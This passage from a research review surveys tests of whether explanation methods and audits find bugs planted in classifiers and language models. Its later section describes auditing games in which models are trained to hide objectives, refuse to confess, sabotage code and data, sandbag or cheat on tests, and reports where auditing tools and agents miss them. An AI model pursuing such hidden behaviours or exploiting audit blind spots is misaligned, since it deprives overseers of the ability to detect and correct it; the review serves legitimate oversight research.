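Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted bugs in classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative and comments as toxic or non-toxic. They added made-up words to some training texts and let these words determine the label. In the simplest version, a single word determined it. In another, a word determined it only if a second word also appeared. In the hardest, the order of two words determined it. If the words were "zib" and "zab", a review with "zib" before "zab" would be labeled negative and one with "zab" before "zib" positive, regardless of the rest of the text.

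Adding the altered texts to the originals made each dataset 20% larger. Two checks confirmed the bug. The model trained on the mixed data had to be close to 100% accurate on new texts labelled by the planted rule, and it was at least 99.7% accurate. A model trained only on the original data had to do no better than chance on those texts, and it scored 50%. The second check rules out other clues to the label in the texts.

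The researchers then measured precision, the share of a method's top-scoring words that belonged to the planted shortcut. For a two-word shortcut, they counted the top two words. They tested the methods on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order. The ranges below cover three datasets and three kinds of shortcut.

| Method | Precision on BERT | Precision on LSTM |
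|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, across all settings | 0.10–0.99 | 0.63–1.00 |
| LIME, which hides random words and watches the output (best-performing setting) | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

No method worked well in every case. The size of the gradient, which some researchers had dismissed as too crude, worked nearly perfectly on BERT. But on the LSTM, it often scored about 0.5 for two-word shortcuts, the score a method gets if it finds one word and misses the other. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its overall size cut precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team using that version had found single-word shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time.

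These results are more encouraging than the X-ray ones, but the test is easier. Every test text contained the shortcut, so the test corresponds to known-signal detection. An engineer looking at ordinary reviews would see no odd words to highlight. The made-up words also break Idahl and colleagues' rule against planting patterns that ordinary data wouldn't contain.

The Bastings test doesn't cover false alarms either. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) does test for them, by adding an irrelevant word such as "peach" to the test sentences and measuring whether explanations wrongly credit it. Even so, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, singles out the Bastings test because it supplies a known answer about what the model relies on, which human judgements about the important words can't do.

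### Newer methods

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts by proposing patterns a classifier might wrongly rely on, instead of explaining its outputs. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The researchers keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data, then check whether the classifier overuses that label when the pattern is present and the label is wrong. Finally, a language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's confidence in the label falls. This last step reverses the spurious score, which adds the signal instead of removing it.

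The final steps matter because a model doesn't necessarily use every pattern in its training data. In a large dataset of sentence pairs, for example, the word "never" tends to appear in pairs whose sentences contradict each other, but a classifier trained on the data may not rely on it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten candidate patterns and confirmed that BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a related model, used six. They found no patterns that sentiment classifiers used.

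The shortcuts in this study arose naturally, so nobody has a complete list and the researchers can't calculate a miss rate. As a partial check, the procedure rediscovered two well-known biases, one towards sentences that share words and one towards negation. But researchers have written about both for years, and the language model that proposes the patterns may have been trained on those papers. A planted pattern would be a better test. The method can also find only patterns that fit in a line of code, which may exclude textual equivalents of the blur, such as a faintly formal tone.

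Someone also has to decide which confirmed patterns are illegitimate. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that learned to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays and relied partly on laterality markers, the marks that show which side of the body is which. The explanations accurately showed this reliance, but in the same way as they showed reliance on cloudy patches in the lungs. Viewers needed knowledge of medicine and of where the images came from to tell the two apart, and they would need it even with a perfectly accurate heat map.

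Much recent work on language models uses sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will match one recognisable concept. If so, an engineer could find "hospital tag" among the active features without having thought to look for it, which would remove the main weakness of concept activation.

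*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders have shown promise when data are scarce or corrupted, particularly with simple spurious features, and may help find mislabelled examples, which the heat maps of 2020 couldn't do. But they often fail on data unlike the training data, and many experiments find no benefit.

Sparse autoencoders may also have particular trouble with spurious correlations. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained them on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. When two true features tended to occur together, the autoencoder mixed part of one into its version of the other. A spurious correlation also involves two things occurring together, so a hospital tag that appears on every pre-puberty X-ray could end up inside a feature that looks like "young hand" and go unnoticed.

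One standard benchmark, Spurious Correlation Removal, shows how much these tests still depend on knowing the bug in advance. As *Aligned Training* (2026) describes it, a classifier learns to predict a person's profession from the autoencoder's features, using data in which profession is correlated with gender. The testers find the features that encode gender, set them to zero and measure the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. A good score shows that the autoencoder kept gender separate from profession, but not that someone who hadn't thought of gender would have found the problem. Researchers now also train hidden behaviours into language models for auditors to find, which comes closer to the position of an engineer who doesn't know what the bug is.

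Attribution methods have moved from pixels and words to autoencoder features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared their scores with the measured effects of switching a feature off or turning it up. The methods agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects, so agreement among them is little evidence that they are right. The researchers also used pairs of texts that differed only in an inserted or deleted piece of sentiment. The area under the ROC curve was 0.79 for insertions but 0.52, close to guessing, for deletions. Park and colleagues' readers also caught additions more easily than omissions.

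## Do explanations help people find a bug planted in a model?

Explanations sometimes help. In the best-known test, graduate students who saw explanations realised that a classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. Later tests, most of which added a group without explanations or a sound model for comparison, gave weaker results. People often became unsure about a faulty model but did not reject it. Some failures occur because the explanations don't show the bug, but people also miss bugs that the explanations do show.

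### Snow behind the wolves

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, an attribution method that randomly hides parts of an input, such as patches of a photograph. To test whether LIME helps people find a bug, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

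The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

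| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as something the classifier might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row is better evidence than the first, because a student who names snow has found the actual flaw. A student who distrusts every classifier would do well on the first row, and the test couldn't identify such students because it didn't include a sound classifier.

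The rise from 12 to 25 students is too large to be chance, but the explanations may not account for all of it. Every student looked at the photographs twice and had to say in between how the classifier worked, so some might have thought of snow on the second look even without the explanations. Both of the classifier's mistakes also made its reliance on snow easy to spot, and 12 students worked out the bug from the photographs and answers alone. A developer who checks a few random photographs could easily see only wolves in snow and huskies on grass, with no such mistakes among them.

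After seeing the explanations, only two students failed to name snow as something the classifier might be using, but three still trusted the classifier. So at least one student trusted the classifier despite thinking it might use snow.

### Comparing a faulty model with a sound one

Ribeiro and colleagues also had people compare two classifiers that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. The messages contained headers and authors' names that happened to predict the label, though nobody had planted them as a bug. One classifier learned from the original messages, and the other from a version without many of these clues. The first classifier scored higher on held-out newsgroup messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%), so anyone going by the usual accuracy test would have picked the wrong one.

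For each explanation method, 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The workers knew something about religion but weren't experts in machine learning. Each saw at most six messages, with at most six highlighted words per explanation. They were good at choosing the better classifier with every method, and did best with LIME's explanations when an algorithm picked messages whose explanations covered many important words without repeating them.

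Choosing between two models is easier than judging one. The workers only had to see which classifier had more odd words, without deciding how many were too many. They also knew enough about religion to see that an author's name has nothing to do with it.

Other workers used the same knowledge to repair the worse classifier. They marked words that it shouldn't use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took a worker about 11 minutes in total, it did much better on the web pages. The researchers had asked these workers which words to remove, so the workers didn't have to discover that anything was wrong.

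Adebayo and colleagues included a sound model in their 2020 study, but participants rated it separately from the faulty ones. The 54 participants, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. For each model they saw pictures of dogs, the breeds that the model named and heat maps, and then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell. One model was sound and the other four tests each had a different problem:

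- a model whose top layer the researchers had reset to random values
- a model trained on random labels
- a sound model applied to breeds that it had never seen
- a model trained on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas and a canyon for beagles

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on the model's answers and failed to identify defective models from the heat maps. This fits the results for the first three problems well. But those problems make the answers visibly wrong, so participants didn't need the heat maps, and their ratings can't show whether they could have used them.

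The background problem is a better test, because the pictures that participants saw had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, and the answers were presumably mostly right. The mean ratings were:

| Model | Gradient maps | SmoothGrad maps | Integrated gradients maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants rated the faulty model more than 1.5 points lower than the sound one. Most said the maps hadn't highlighted the part of the picture they expected. These results are more encouraging than the paper's conclusion, although the ratings varied widely and some participants still recommended the faulty model. With integrated gradients, participants rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one, so people who saw only those maps would have had no useful warning.

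The study can't show how much the maps helped, because every participant had them. A tester might notice from the pictures alone that every Chihuahua has blue sky behind it. Adebayo and colleagues add that people may have relied on the model's answers because they could recognise the breeds themselves, and might behave differently on a task they know nothing about.

### Telling people what to suspect

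In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues added a group that saw no explanations and told only some of the 200 participants about possible spurious signals. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, this time on how likely they were to recommend deploying them. The table gives the median ratings, and an asterisk marks results that the researchers report as statistically significant, apparently compared with the group that saw no explanations.

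| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Training-point ranking | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had been told about possible signals and had concept activation scores gave the faulty model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues count this as the only case in which people rejected the model.

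Among participants who knew nothing about possible signals, all three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, and all three differences were significant. But a 3 means undecided, and a company could still deploy a model its testers are undecided about. Training-point ranking also lowered the sound model's median from 4 to 3, so it seems to have made people more suspicious in general. Heat maps and concept activation lowered the median only for the faulty model, which is some sign that people could tell the two models apart.

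General suspicion may also explain part of concept activation's success. Participants who knew about possible signals rated both the faulty model and the sound model a point lower than those who didn't, so the gap between the two models was one point either way. By that measure, heat maps did as well as concept activation, and telling people what to suspect made them stricter but no better at telling the models apart.

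Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. If each participant used only one kind of explanation, each median comes from about 25 people. The group that had no explanation but knew about possible signals rated the faulty model higher than the sound one. That is probably chance, and it shows roughly how noisy the medians are.

Still, concept activation could plausibly help people who have been told what to suspect, because its scores are labelled with the names of concepts. If "hospital tag" is one of the concepts on the chart, someone who has heard about hospital tags can read off the answer. With a heat map, they would have to notice the bright patch, recognise what it covers and decide that the model shouldn't be using it.

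### Data scientists with standard tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a more realistic task. Each got a notebook containing data, a trained model and one of two widely used interpretability tools. The model used 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six people used a generalized additive model, or GAM, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a plot can show exactly how the prediction changes with, for example, age. Five used SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the features.

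The researchers planted several problems that other data scientists had described in interviews. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age. Programmers often fill in missing values with the average, and here it taught the model that 38-year-olds tend to be high earners. A plot of the model's prediction against age therefore has a spike at 38.

| Planted problem | What the researchers asked about | Found by |
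|---|---|---|
| Ages replaced with 38 | How age relates to income | 4 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two features | How each one relates to income | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours put into arbitrary bands | How hours relate to income | 3 of 11 |
| "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." listed as different jobs | How type of employer relates to income | 1 of 11 |

The questions directed people to the right feature, which is more help than a developer usually gets, but most people still missed each problem. Ten of the 11 did recognise that a model trained on 1994 data might not work on current data, but the researchers had asked them that question directly.

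These counts come from very few people, all of whom used a tool, so the study doesn't show whether the tools helped. It found that professionals can be shown the spike and asked about age without recognising the spike as a problem. In the study's wider results, which include a survey of 197 data scientists, few people could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, even with a tutorial.

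### Was the answer in the explanation?

When people miss a planted bug, the explanation may not have contained the evidence, or they may have failed to use it. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find out which, called SimEvals, that trains a machine learning model to give the right answer from the same information a human participant would see. If the trained model can't distinguish datasets with the bug from datasets without it, the explanation probably doesn't contain what a person would need.

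They tried this with the bug that replaced ages with 38. They made many datasets from the census records, some with the bug and some without, and trained a classifier on each. The trained judge had to determine whether a dataset had the bug, based on the classifier's predictions and, in most conditions, explanations of them. They gave the same task to 80 Mechanical Turk workers, 20 per condition. Each worker practised on 15 cases with feedback and then judged 15 more without it. Each case showed 1,000 data points on a chart.

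| Information | Trained judge, 1 data point | Trained judge, 10 | Trained judge, 1,000 | People, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2% | 84% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 64.8% | 87.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME | 55.2% | 56.9% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 57.5% | 57.4% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

With enough data points, SHAP and GAM explanations contained all the evidence needed to find the bug, and the trained judge scored 100%. People with these explanations did significantly better than people with LIME or with predictions only. But they were still wrong about a third of the time, even though they had practised on the same bug, so they left much of the evidence unused. LIME's explanations contained much less evidence, and people who had them did about as well as chance.

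People with SHAP did 27 points better than people who saw only the predictions, but this gap probably overstates the benefit of SHAP. The predictions-only group did worse than a coin toss, perhaps because they had learned a misleading cue during practice. People with SHAP did only 17 points better than a coin toss.

The best explanation also depends on the question. In another test, Chen and colleagues asked people whether raising one feature, such as someone's age, would raise the model's output. People with LIME were right 69.4% of the time, while people with SHAP, GAM or no explanation were right less than half the time. The trained judge also did far better with LIME. A method that did well in one user study may therefore be the wrong one for a developer looking for a different bug.

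Chen and colleagues warn against treating the trained judge's accuracy as a forecast of people's accuracy. Before paying for a study with people, researchers can use SimEvals to discard explanations that couldn't help anyone. But SimEvals can't show whether an explanation would alert someone to an unfamiliar bug, because the judge learns from labelled examples of that bug. The classifier that Cardozo and colleagues trained to recognise faulty models from their explanations had the same limitation.

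In an earlier, simpler study with simulated people, Ribeiro and colleagues planted ten meaningless features in product reviews. These features predicted the label in the training data but not in the test data, so a classifier that relied on them would do worse there. The simulated person recognised every planted feature that appeared in an explanation and chose the classifier that relied on them less. This tests whether explanations reveal the planted features, but it assumes that people will recognise a feature as meaningless. The census study suggests that this assumption is too generous.

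### When more information doesn't help

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) studied models that people can inspect directly, without a separate explanation method. In their experiments, they showed 3,800 participants models that made identical predictions but differed in the number of features used and in whether participants could see the models' workings. The models predicted house prices, according to Adebayo and colleagues (2020).

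People who could see inside a model with few features were better at predicting its output. They were no better at following its advice when they should have, and people who could see inside a model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information overloaded them. Someone busy with the numbers in a formula may not ask whether the predicted price is absurd. The study tested whether people could spot bad predictions, not whether they could find a hidden defect in the model, but it shows that people can understand a model better and still be worse at catching its errors.

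*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports a milder result from medicine. In one of the studies it covers, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The model had no planted bug, and a map can't add much when the prediction is already good. Repeating the study with a model that relies on something irrelevant would be more informative, because it would test whether the maps stop doctors from following bad advice.

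The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heat maps highly for trust and clarity. But a survey can't show whether those clinicians would notice when a heat map revealed a bad model.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

In several of these studies, people saw that something was wrong and still didn't reject the model. Most of the quality testers in the 2020 study said the heat maps for the background model highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but not all of them refused to recommend it. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing suspicious things about it. They did so even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense, though this was less true of more experienced people.

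Participants may approve a faulty model partly because nothing bad happens to them if they do. A tester who sees a strange heat map beside a correct answer also has some reason to blame the map, which is often sensible because the maps are so unreliable. A low rejection rate therefore doesn't mean that few people noticed the bug. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this confusion by asking people what the classifier was using as well as whether they trusted it. A rating alone, like the medians in the 2022 study, doesn't separate what people noticed from how much it bothered them.

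### What made the difference

Explanations worked best when the bug was easy to see in them. Snow, an author's name and a spike at age 38 show up in the right kind of explanation, and an ordinary person can understand why each is suspicious. A blurred background barely shows up on a heat map, so people are unlikely to find it there.

Whether knowing what to suspect helped is less clear. Only the 2022 study compared people who knew about possible signals with people who didn't, and those who knew weren't clearly better at telling the faulty model from the sound one. Concept activation does require a suspected signal, because it tests only the concepts that somebody supplies. Software could in principle supply them, and Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts pictures into segments and tests each one as a concept. It picked out the hospital tag as a separate segment in only a quarter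 of the examples, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

People also need to see inputs that reveal the bug. Idahl and colleagues trained a classifier on film reviews after removing every negative review that contained the word "movie". The classifier learned to treat "movie" as a sign of a positive review, and its accuracy on test reviews containing the word fell to 47.5%. The bug is easy to notice in some explanations of reviews that contain the word, but these make up less than 3.3% of the reviews. A developer who reads explanations for ten random reviews has at most a 29% chance of seeing one, and would need to read about 70 to have a 90% chance. Even then, one highlighted "movie" in a favourable review might not look suspicious.

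Everyone in the husky experiment saw two revealing mistakes, and an algorithm chose the newsgroup messages, so the workers had much less searching to do. A developer with a large dataset could use a similar algorithm, but an algorithm that looks for the words a classifier uses most often may miss a bug that affects one review in thirty.

A sound model for comparison is the hardest of these aids to get in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues could make one only because they knew which clues to remove from the newsgroup messages. A hospital that doesn't know about a tag on its X-rays can't remove it, but it could train a second classifier on another hospital's X-rays and ask people to compare the two sets of explanations. The second classifier might have bugs of its own, but its heat maps would be less likely to highlight the tag unless the other hospital used the same tag in the same way.

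## What do audits of language models with planted behaviours show?

An auditing game is a planted-bug test for language models. One team trains a hidden objective, habit or secret into a model, and an auditor who doesn't know what it is tries to find it. Human auditors have succeeded in two published games. In the larger studies the auditor is an AI agent, a program that chooses its own next steps, and its success rate depends heavily on how the team trained the model. An agent's success shows that the evidence could be found, but it doesn't show that a person has understood it.

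### Games with human auditors

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their language model's hidden objective was to exploit the supposed preferences of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), which analyses the same language model, the researchers gave it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and then trained it to hide them. One belief was that reward models give recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate.

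*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and that three found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds that the tools included sparse autoencoders, and that teams identified the objective by looking at which features were active.

Each team had to identify the objective, a stricter test than rating a suspicious model from 1 to 5, as the testers of image classifiers did. But one model and four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and a team can't repeat the test on the same model once it knows the answer. People may also do worse with less access. In a 2025 game run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could see only a model's inputs and outputs failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

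We can't tell from either result how often auditors would accuse a benign model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did include benign models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wanted to know whether its audits of new models would catch one that was sabotaging the company. They trained three saboteurs, which did things like deleting data and making harmful changes to code, and two benign models for comparison. An automated agent called Petri then held about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to study the results and say which models were saboteurs.

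The researcher identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model. The agent's report and average scores pointed to only one saboteur, and he found the other two by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The agent's summaries of single conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence got lost in the overall report, partly because the benign models also behaved erratically.

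This is good evidence that a person adds something, because the auditor saw actual examples of sabotage and could say what was wrong. It is weaker evidence about how reliable such audits are. There was only one auditor, and tossing a coin for each model would give a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. The saboteurs also did not try to hide what they were doing.

### Measuring what a tool adds

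AI agents can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one agent, which held hundreds of conversations at once, uncovered seven of ten behaviours planted in test models. Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations on AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess when asked.

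The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), it had to submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. The auditor tested each target model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

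The relevant measure is uplift, the success rate with a tool minus the same auditor's success rate without it. The auditor without the tool is the control, like the group that saw no explanations in the studies of image classifiers. If a model flatters everyone, an agent can find the flattery without a tool, so its success with one doesn't show that the tool helped.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate | Uplift in points |
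|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | – |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Forced openings, with a helper model | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

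In text completion, the target model continues plain text outside any conversation. In the second technique, it writes what a user might say next, and in the third, it must begin its answer with words the auditor chose. The helper is another model that writes many varied prompts for the technique and runs them all. The techniques improved results only when the helper did this, so the gain came from using them with many different prompts.

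One of the 14 behaviours was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the target, since it had no reason to mention Anthropic. When the helper had the target write users' messages, many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

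Tools that read the model's internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four points on those with the stronger training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders gave little overall benefit on any type of model, though they helped with particular behaviours. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's score from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 by showing features related to AI governance. Three other tools scored 14 or 15 out of 16 on the same model.

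These rates are for an agent that knew there was something to find. It also had ten guesses, so an agent that always listed ten common complaints about chatbots would get some models right without evidence. Subtracting the baseline removes much of this luck. The benchmark can't provide a false-alarm rate because it has no models without planted behaviours. A newer method looks for a hidden behaviour by training the model a little further on examples of a suspected one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) acknowledges that this method's rates of misses and false alarms are also unknown, and that an auditor must already have examples of the kind of behaviour to look for.

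### Evidence that the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could bring up the right evidence without improving the agent's results, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent never used the tool, as in two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion without a helper. In other cases, the tool's output misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these up.

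In other cases the agent saw the evidence but didn't understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the planted behaviour. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't test for the cheating. Similarly, data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study looked at a spike at age 38 and saw no problem.

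Despite the resemblance, the agent's scores may not predict people's. A programmer might recognise at once why the test formats matter, but no person would want to read a tool's report on every word of 50 prompts. Measuring how much these tools help people would require a game with enough human auditors to compare those who have the tool with those who don't.

### Are planted behaviours like natural ones?

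Researchers usually plant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on data concentrated on that behaviour. This can leave unusually clear traces. *Diff Mining* compares a fine-tuned model with its original and lists the words whose scores changed most. For the model from the 2025 game, the list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the 52 beliefs. A behaviour that developed gradually over months of ordinary training might not leave such clear traces.

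Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They trained small models to have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods for each habit and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit displayed it about equally often. If the tools measured only how strong a habit was, their scores should have been about the same across methods.

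The scores varied widely, and the ranking of the seven methods of planting a habit changed with the habit, tool and base model. Models were often among the hardest to read when the researchers had worked the habit into the developer's original training data, which is probably the method closest to how a natural habit arises. Models that had learned the habit from another model's answers differed more from the rest. Activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, identified the habit 16.3% of the time in these models and 41.1% of the time in the others. Shuffling the training data made little difference to the cake models, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the variation.

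The same study found that most of the tools' successes depended on having the original model for comparison. An auditor of a new commercial model may not have a suitable model to compare against.

All this suggests that planted behaviours are too easy to find, but they can also be too hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that narrow fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities. They examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule about which cars to buy, answering only yes or no. Some could no longer explain a decision when asked, which left the auditor with less evidence. They retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method. The models whose general abilities recovered most also tended to be those whose rule became easier to find with the logit lens, which shows which words a model's internal activity points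 to partway through its calculations.

So nobody can simply lower the published success rates to correct for the planting. The habits Szablewski and colleagues studied were also harmless, and their models were tiny by current standards. Their results give good reason to distrust any single rate, but they don't show what the rate would be for a natural behaviour in a large model.

### Testing explanations of natural behaviour

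When nobody planted a behaviour, researchers have no known cause to compare an explanation with, but they can still check the explanation by changing the supposed cause. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) does this on a large scale, testing whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different.

Researchers ran a model on thousands of real users' prompts, 30 times each, and had a second model pick out surprising behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B said that a short function called with the numbers 10 and 2 would return values from 2 to 9, when the right range was 2 to 11. An investigating agent then reran the prompt with various edits. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the error from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30, so Gemma had evidently been relying on the names.

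The researchers turned each edit into a claim, such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this error occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the cases in between. A predictor, also an AI model, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could consult a tool that reads Gemma's internal activity. These tools included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the activity in ordinary words.

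The scores below are areas under the ROC curve for 1,294 claims about Gemma, so 0.5 is guessing.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved performance, and two clearly worsened Gemini's. More tool calls and different prompts didn't help, and the result was the same for a second target model.

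The tools did change the predictor's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus correctly identified fewer of the edits that mattered (63%, down from 73%) and more of those that didn't (81%, up from 74%). Its signal-detection sensitivity (*d′*) barely changed, from 1.26 to 1.21, while its criterion rose from 0.02 to 0.27, so the tool made Opus more reluctant to say that an edit mattered but no better at telling which ones did.

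Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the tools' descriptions, which covered the feature and the behaviour but almost never included the causal link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included it for 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video site, and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that the default didn't matter. Without those descriptions, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

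The researchers contrast this with auditing games, where they say the same kinds of tools clearly helped. They argue that a planted habit seems out of place, such as chocolate in an unrelated conversation, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. That is plausible, but the contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, tools of this kind helped modestly on the easiest models and gave no average benefit on the hardest.

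The two tests also involve different tasks. An auditor in a game has to discover an unknown behaviour, while Karvonen and colleagues' predictor knows the behaviour and judges one proposed cause. Tools that fail at the second task could still help with the first, even for natural behaviours. Researchers would need to give auditors both planted and natural behaviours in the same kind of test to separate the effect of planting from the effect of the task.

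Karvonen and colleagues looked at whether the tools are better at suggesting causes than at judging them. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed why a model behaved oddly, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, both models named the published cause within their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Four cases are very few, and they had been chosen for publication, but in these four the autoencoder had found little that a good guesser would have missed.

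## Do better interfaces or AI reviewers find what unaided readers miss?

Both can, but the gains are uneven. Undergraduates located the faulty step in a maths explanation 85% of the time when an interface showed the reasoning as a diagram, and 66% of the time when they read it as text. The pooled comments of several AI reviewers covered 93 of the 100 errors that a researcher had planted in ten psychology papers. But AI reviewers often miss omissions, and some reject so much sound work that their high hit rates mean little.

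### Redrawing the reasoning

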